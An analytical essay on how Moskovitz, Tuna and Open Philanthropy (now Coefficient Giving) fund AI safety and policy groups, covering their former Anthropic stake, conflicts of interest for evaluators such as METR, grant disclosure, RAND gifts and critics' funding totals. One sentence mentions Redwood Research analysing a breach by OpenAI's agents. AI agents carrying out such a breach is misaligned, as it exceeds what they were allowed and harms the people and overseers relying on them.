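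The interests matched better on chip exports. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny, while serving in the Biden White House, brought in Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. Buchanan became one of the main architects of the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, complained in letters to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy for the benefit of "their organizations' funders", and he named Moskovitz.

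Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary during this period, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so Open Philanthropy's grants did not pay for his work in the White House. Buchanan said he complied with all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. An investor in Anthropic might well support chip controls for financial reasons, but anyone who worries about Chinese military power might support them too. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

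### What happened to the Anthropic shares

The couple gave up the shares in early 2025, when the stake had reportedly grown to about $500 million. According to the Washington Examiner, Moskovitz transferred it "to his charity" to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Levine, now speaking for the couple, told The New York Times that the couple had moved the shares to a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them. The couple had already given the shares away when OpenAI's lawyer raised the matter of backers' shares in October 2025.

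Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion to $965 billion by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If the stake grew in proportion, it was worth about $7.8 billion. Kevin Bass, a critic who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), put it at more than $7.7 billion in September, perhaps by similar arithmetic. Anthropic then went public on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a record according to the Associated Press. At that valuation, the same calculation would put the stake at about $12 billion. The real figure is probably lower, because Anthropic has issued new shares since early 2025, so each old share is now a smaller part of the company.

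Public sources still don't establish which nonprofit received the stake, and Levine declined to name it. Bass asserts that it is the Good Ventures Foundation, the obvious candidate, but the foundation's latest tax return in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* can't confirm this because it covers the year to June 2024, before the transfer. The return lists Tuna as president and Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer, and both are unpaid directors. If the foundation holds the shares, the couple can't keep the proceeds, but they still have a large say over when to sell and what the money pays for.

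"Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing", Moskovitz told The New York Times when Anthropic listed, in an article that Jacobine (2026) reposted as *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. He added that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. An investor who cared only about the price would be unlikely to say this on the day of the listing, though Moskovitz had little to lose once he no longer owned the shares. His statement also suggests that the investment had not achieved what he hoped in 2023.

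### Profit and dependence

Suppose a donor gives a charity shares worth $500 million, and the charity spends 5% of its assets each year, roughly what American law requires of private foundations. The shares then support $25 million of grants a year. If they rise to $7.7 billion, they support $385 million, slightly more than the $377 million that the Good Ventures Foundation paid out in the year to June 2024. The donor is no richer, and any tax deduction he received for the gift is worth less than the shares he gave up. If the shares then fall by half, the charity has over $190 million less to give away each year, but the donor is no poorer.

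The transfer made Moskovitz's pledge much firmer, and it is a strong answer to the charge that he stands to profit. But it does not remove the incentive to want Anthropic to do well. People at a charity that holds the shares could want this for entirely unselfish reasons, because a higher share price would fund more malaria nets or safety research.

Bass says that Anthropic stock makes up most of the Good Ventures Foundation's portfolio. The foundation had $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024. If the rest of the portfolio has stayed about the same size, a $7.7 billion stake would be roughly half of the total, and a $12 billion stake would be about 60%. His claim is therefore plausible if the foundation holds the stock.

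### Can groups funded this way judge Anthropic?

Bass's main target was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Bass replied that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll" because Anthropic's success enriches the foundation behind METR's funders.

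Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, made a more careful case two days later. METR takes no cash from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models, which Gyges thinks is worth millions of dollars. Its recent funding also includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR all along, but admits having no proof. Gyges worries even more about personal ties. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. METR has only about 35 employees, and Anthropic could end the arrangement at any time.

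METR's best reply came months earlier, in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses). METR said it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said it had generally been stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public, questioning the methodology of its risk report in October 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

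The policy shows that Bass's remark about the payroll is wrong, but it does not rule out money from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares. Such money probably puts only weak pressure on METR. If a damning METR report cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the charity in the example would lose $770 million, and its grants would fall by about $39 million a year. It would spread this loss over all its causes, so only a small part would reach METR, through Coefficient Giving and RAND. METR would surely suffer more if people discovered that it had hidden a danger. Gyges's points about friendship and access are harder to answer, because evaluators who want to keep their access to a company have a reason to be tactful whoever pays them.

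Dependence could also affect which groups get funded. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". To support this accusation, she would have to show that the shares explain the refusal better than the staff's opinion of her group does. Moskovitz's call for Anthropic to slow down makes her explanation less likely.

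The incentive is reversed when a grantee investigates one of Anthropic's competitors. Redwood Research, which helped analyse the breach by OpenAI's agents, depends on a large grant from Coefficient Giving, and a funder with money in Anthropic might gain if OpenAI looked bad. Stan describes independent scrutiny of AI as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning its funding rises and falls with the value of the companies it examines.

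Donations from Anthropic's founders and employees could create a much more direct conflict of interest. The founders' pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price, about nine times the highest estimate of Moskovitz's old stake. Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led the revision, conceded that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" to nonprofits that might do the reviews. METR's stated rule on donations excludes executives but not every ordinary employee. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that it is always risky to pay people to hold you accountable. Berger said of AI companies, in his interview with Smith, that "you don't necessarily want them regulating themselves". That is also a reason not to fund most of the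 oversight with fortunes made at those companies.

The conflict of interest from Moskovitz's old stake is easier to fix. Now that Anthropic is a public company, the nonprofit could sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere, so its grant budget would no longer depend on the success of a company that its grantees assess.

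## What the funders disclose and what critics want disclosed

Coefficient Giving lists most of its grants online, with the recipient, amount and date, so the claim that the funding is secret is easier to check than the claims about control and profit. Critics can still object that staff leave some grants out, and that outsiders can see little of how grantees use the money.

### The grants database

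According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of the organization's funds has a database of "the vast majority" of the grants it has ever made. Staff usually publish an entry within a few months, though they sometimes wait for the grantee to announce the grant first. Some entries combine several similar grants. In rare cases, staff publish nothing because an entry could threaten the grantee's safety or privacy or make its work much less effective.

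Open Philanthropy's earlier policy, *Our process for publishing grant pages*, gives examples of these exceptions. Some grantees live in countries whose governments have targeted people who run charitable projects, and some ask for privacy. Others "work on contentious political issues", where publicity could help their opponents prepare. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also stopped naming most individual grantees but still published the amounts.

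Few people would object to protecting a charity worker from a hostile government. The political exception is more awkward, because AI policy is contentious and the critics are among the opponents who might prepare if grants were disclosed. The policy therefore lets staff withhold the grants that critics most want to see. Moskovitz once asked a Forum user whether they would accept one person's assurance that there were "good reasons not to provide more details", or would ask for the reasons. People who already distrust him will ask, and Coefficient Giving could partly satisfy them by publishing the number and total value of the withheld grants in each area. Outsiders could then judge how rare these grants are without anyone being exposed.

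Good Ventures keeps its own list of grants, which anyone can download as a spreadsheet. It gives each grant's title, organisation, topics, date and amount. Grants that Open Philanthropy recommended appear on both funders' lists, so adding the two together would count them twice. Some entries are also unclear. For October 2020, the Good Ventures list shows two general support grants to a group called Frontline Dads under the same title, one of $600,000 and one of $60,000. These could be two separate grants, or one grant entered twice, once with an extra zero.

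American private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns, so a grant from the Good Ventures Foundation should eventually appear there even if staff keep it out of the database. But a donor-advised fund doesn't have to disclose in its return which donor suggested which grant, so the database may be the only public record linking those grants to Moskovitz and Tuna.

Open Philanthropy once tried to explain every grant in detail. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, wrote that it stopped because the explanations took too much effort and general readers rarely offered useful criticism. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk deserved money, and they still gave only a broad outline. He also wanted to use the word "transparency" less, since it suggested that the organisation would explain everything.

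The argument about the work involved is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to existing material. A Forum user who wanted more than a paragraph per grant suggested publishing sections of the original application, which would take almost no extra work. Karnofsky's other argument is weaker. He wrote that staff might delay publishing even the date, amount and recipient of a grant if it carried "a serious risk of misinterpretation", and gave AI as a subject where people might think the organisation was "anti-technology and alarmist". Sacks made much the same accusation nine years later. A grant disclosed late is likely to look worse to someone like Sacks than one that was public from the start.

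The database would have been an obvious reply to the charge of secrecy. Staff advertised it in routine newsletters, such as one in which Gabriela Romero sent readers to "our public database". But Levine did not mention it in the remarks that Politico printed in 2023, and Roytburg published a spokesperson's answer to Sacks that did not mention it either. The closest defence is Karnofsky's claim in 2016 that the website already showed "a higher degree of openness than any other funder we’re aware of". Moskovitz has said more generally that people often claim nobody scrutinises Open Philanthropy while scrutinising it themselves.

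### Following the money to RAND

After giving RAND $15.5 million in 2023, Open Philanthropy gave another $2.5 million, apparently in July 2024, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. Muehlhauser recommended the gift, and Matheny used it for a training programme in technology policy and a fund for research that policymakers need, according to Open Philanthropy's page on the gift. Open Philanthropy also records a further $6 million, recommended by Trevor Levin of its AI governance team, which Matheny assigned to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

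Another $2.5 million followed in May 2025. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* again names Muehlhauser and lists four uses, including RAND's graduate school and a new research centre on China. These five gifts come to $26.5 million.

This is a lot for a private donor to volunteer, but it doesn't show how Matheny divided the last gift among its four uses, which researchers were paid from it, or what those researchers then told officials. Open Philanthropy may not have known all of this either, since a donor that lets the recipient decide how to spend a gift will have less information about the spending. Critics who want donors to leave think tanks alone and also to account for everything the think tanks do are asking for two things that are hard to combine. RAND would be better placed to publish the missing details.

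Some of the missing details matter. In April 2023, the month of the first gift, Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed his proposal for AI licensing to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, he told them it was "not a RAND report" and asked them to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". A RAND spokesperson said Alstott asked for this because the document was not final. Nothing public shows that the gift paid for the proposal, but no entry in the database mentioned the proposal, although it was already circulating in Congress.

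RAND can also pass money on to other organisations. METR received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, but the database would list that money as a payment to RAND.

Journalists can sometimes fill such gaps when the government is involved. The Washington Examiner used a freedom-of-information request to find out how Matheny had brought Buchanan into the White House and who had paid his salary. Nobody has a right under that law to see a private donor's internal records.

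Open Philanthropy was less forthcoming about Horizon. When Politico asked how much it had spent on the fellows since the first grant of nearly $3 million, Levine would not say, explaining that the number was "in flux" because it depended on how many fellows and host offices chose to extend for another year. That is a fair reason not to predict the final cost, but Levine could still have said how much Open Philanthropy had paid so far. Refusing probably did more harm than disclosing the figure would have. Part of the figure came out anyway when the Washington Examiner reported Good Ventures' $11.8 million for Horizon.

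### What critics asked for

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He thought paying congressional fellows through Horizon looked like an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy experts in Congress through a foundation that only appeared separate.

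Politico printed no direct reply to Skaggs. Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups, such as TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows in Congress. This shows that the arrangement is normal, but it could still need better disclosure. A stronger answer would have been that much of the information was already public. Politico found the fellows' posts and biographies on Horizon's own website, and a page on Open Philanthropy's site described the work they would do, so the two organisations did little to hide the connection. Still, a lobbyist or constituent who met a fellow in a Senate office would have had to look up Horizon and then its funder. Fellows could easily meet Skaggs's demand by naming both when they introduced themselves.

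Tim Stretton wanted to keep fellows off any issue in which their funder has specific policy interests, so disclosure alone would not satisfy him. He also said they should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on subjects where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy's page had promised that fellows would draft legislation and educate lawmakers. Zwetsloot and Levine answered with their general denials about policy goals and money, which do not address a rule based on the funder's interests.

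The better argument against Stretton's rule is that Congress would lose a lot of expertise. Donors who pay for AI specialists usually care about AI policy, so a strict version would exclude most of them. Zwetsloot told Politico that government offices should ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. He hoped that programmes like his would one day be "no longer necessary". Until Congress pays for those experts, the rule would probably leave some offices more dependent on lobbyists, whose employers also have policy interests.

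After Good Ventures withdrew from some sub-causes in 2024, Forum users made a more modest request. They asked for a list of the areas it was leaving, so that other donors and people thinking of starting an organisation would know which areas would soon be short of money. Berger's announcement had included one example of a subject Good Ventures would not fund, research on digital minds, but no full list. Other users compiled a partial list from what they had heard.

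Moskovitz did not supply the list, but he gave a reason for saying little. He wrote that people wanted to debate the borders of the decision, and he explained why the couple had not communicated more thoroughly on the Forum: "Because we've communicated on the forum before". His reluctance is easy to sympathise with, since he was answering criticism in the comments and in private messages at the same time. But the users had a good case for wanting the list. A database of grants is a poor guide to which subjects a donor has stopped funding, because a gap in the entries may take a year or more to become noticeable. A list of subjects would also have revealed much less about individual grantees than the database already does.

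In another Forum thread, a poster asked whether the movement should audit Moskovitz himself, a natural question after FTX collapsed. Moskovitz answered that if another major donor appeared with "a more mysterious financial background than mine", people "should totally pressure them to undergo an audit". His own background is less mysterious, since his fortune comes mainly from Facebook and Asana, both listed companies with audited accounts. He also doubted that the next scandal would look like FTX, and predicted that the movement would again fail to spot it in time.

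An audit would show whether a donor's money is real, which was the problem at FTX, but not whether he uses it to influence policy, the complaint Politico and Sacks made. It might have established which nonprofit now holds the couple's Anthropic shares, which Levine declined to say.

### Adding up the money

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher whose figures Sacks cited, has done more than any other critic to total these grants. An early total appears in *2023*, her Techdirt review of that year's alarm about AI. She wrote that effective altruist organisations had put half a billion dollars into "AI existential risk" since 2014, mainly through Open Philanthropy. She left out money for nearer-term problems such as privacy and the labour market. Her sources were the funders' websites and two public collections of donation records, OpenBook and Vipul Naik's Donation List.

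It is hard to describe the funding as hidden, since one researcher could trace half a billion dollars of it from these sources, without leaked or subpoenaed documents. But she would probably miss any grant that staff withheld, so her figures could be too low.

The jump to "over $1 billion" comes instead from adding $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. In a post on X preserved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that two summaries of the public data, one of $500 million and one of $883 million, had left this sum out. Including it, she put the totals at about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The $665 million was the value of a cryptocurrency donation that the institute received in 2021 from Ethereum co-creator Vitalik Buterin. It did not come from Moskovitz, and it measures what the institute received rather than what it spent.

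The donation also casts doubt on Weiss-Blatt's statement to Fortune that Open Philanthropy was "by far" the largest donor. By her lower total, Buterin's gift was larger than everything Open Philanthropy and the other funders had given combined. By her higher total of $883 million, Open Philanthropy would have had to give more than three-quarters of the money to match him. Relying on public records, she had earlier written in Techdirt that Elon Musk provided nearly 90% of the institute's funds, which cannot be true of its whole history if Buterin gave it $665 million.

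By October 2026 her total had reached $2.879 billion. About 71% of it, or roughly $2 billion, came from Coefficient Giving, clearly the largest donor by her count. Such a total can exceed the money actually spent if it includes transfers between grantees or planned grants. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to a think tank, which passes all of it to a group that tests AI models, and the donor plans to give another $5 million next year. Adding the grant, the transfer and the plan gives $25 million, but only $10 million has left the donor, and the group that tests models may have spent very little of it so far.

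Counting large pledges can greatly increase a funding total. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report from a conservative advocacy group, describes a "$43 billion pipeline" of money from effective altruist donors and people connected with Anthropic. The report counts $5.9 billion already deployed and another $37.8 billion pledged. About 86% of the total has therefore not been spent, and some of it may never go to AI policy.

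Weiss-Blatt concludes from her map of hundreds of organisations that the movement is "top down", while Adelstein told Roytburg that the reality is "more fragmented and less sinister". Even a complete record of payments would not settle this disagreement, because it can show that the groups share a funder but not that the funder directs them. Showing that would take other evidence, such as emails or staff testimony.

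### The other side's money

Some critics of the AI safety movement's funding have funders of their own. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups were promoting much of the online criticism that followed a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic that September. Johnston is himself a participant in the dispute. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against AI companies, and published the analysis in its outlet, Model Republic. He grants that many well-funded groups are also trying to spread their message about AI risk, and that "any powerful interest group deserves skepticism".

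In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* gave more specific evidence. It reported that more than 80 influencers on X had probably taken money to share articles favourable to the AI industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of their posts did not mention payment. One post that did mention it named Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors and has connections to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. If this is right, these campaigns were much more secretive than Open Philanthropy, which published its gifts to RAND with the name of the person who recommended them.

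But not all of the industry's supporters are so secretive. Leading the Future, the super PAC backed by tech investors, has to report its donors to the Federal Election Commission. Hashim and Irwin (2026) could therefore report in October, in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Its disclosure is stricter than Coefficient Giving's in one respect, because a super PAC must file by a fixed date even when the news helps its opponents, while Coefficient Giving decides for itself which grants are too sensitive to publish.

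Undisclosed payments to influencers give people a reason to distrust Sacks's allies when they complain about hidden money, but the payments have no bearing on whether a senator's office knew who was paying its Horizon fellow, or on what RAND did with $26.5 million. A lawmaker who hears from both sides needs to know who funds each.
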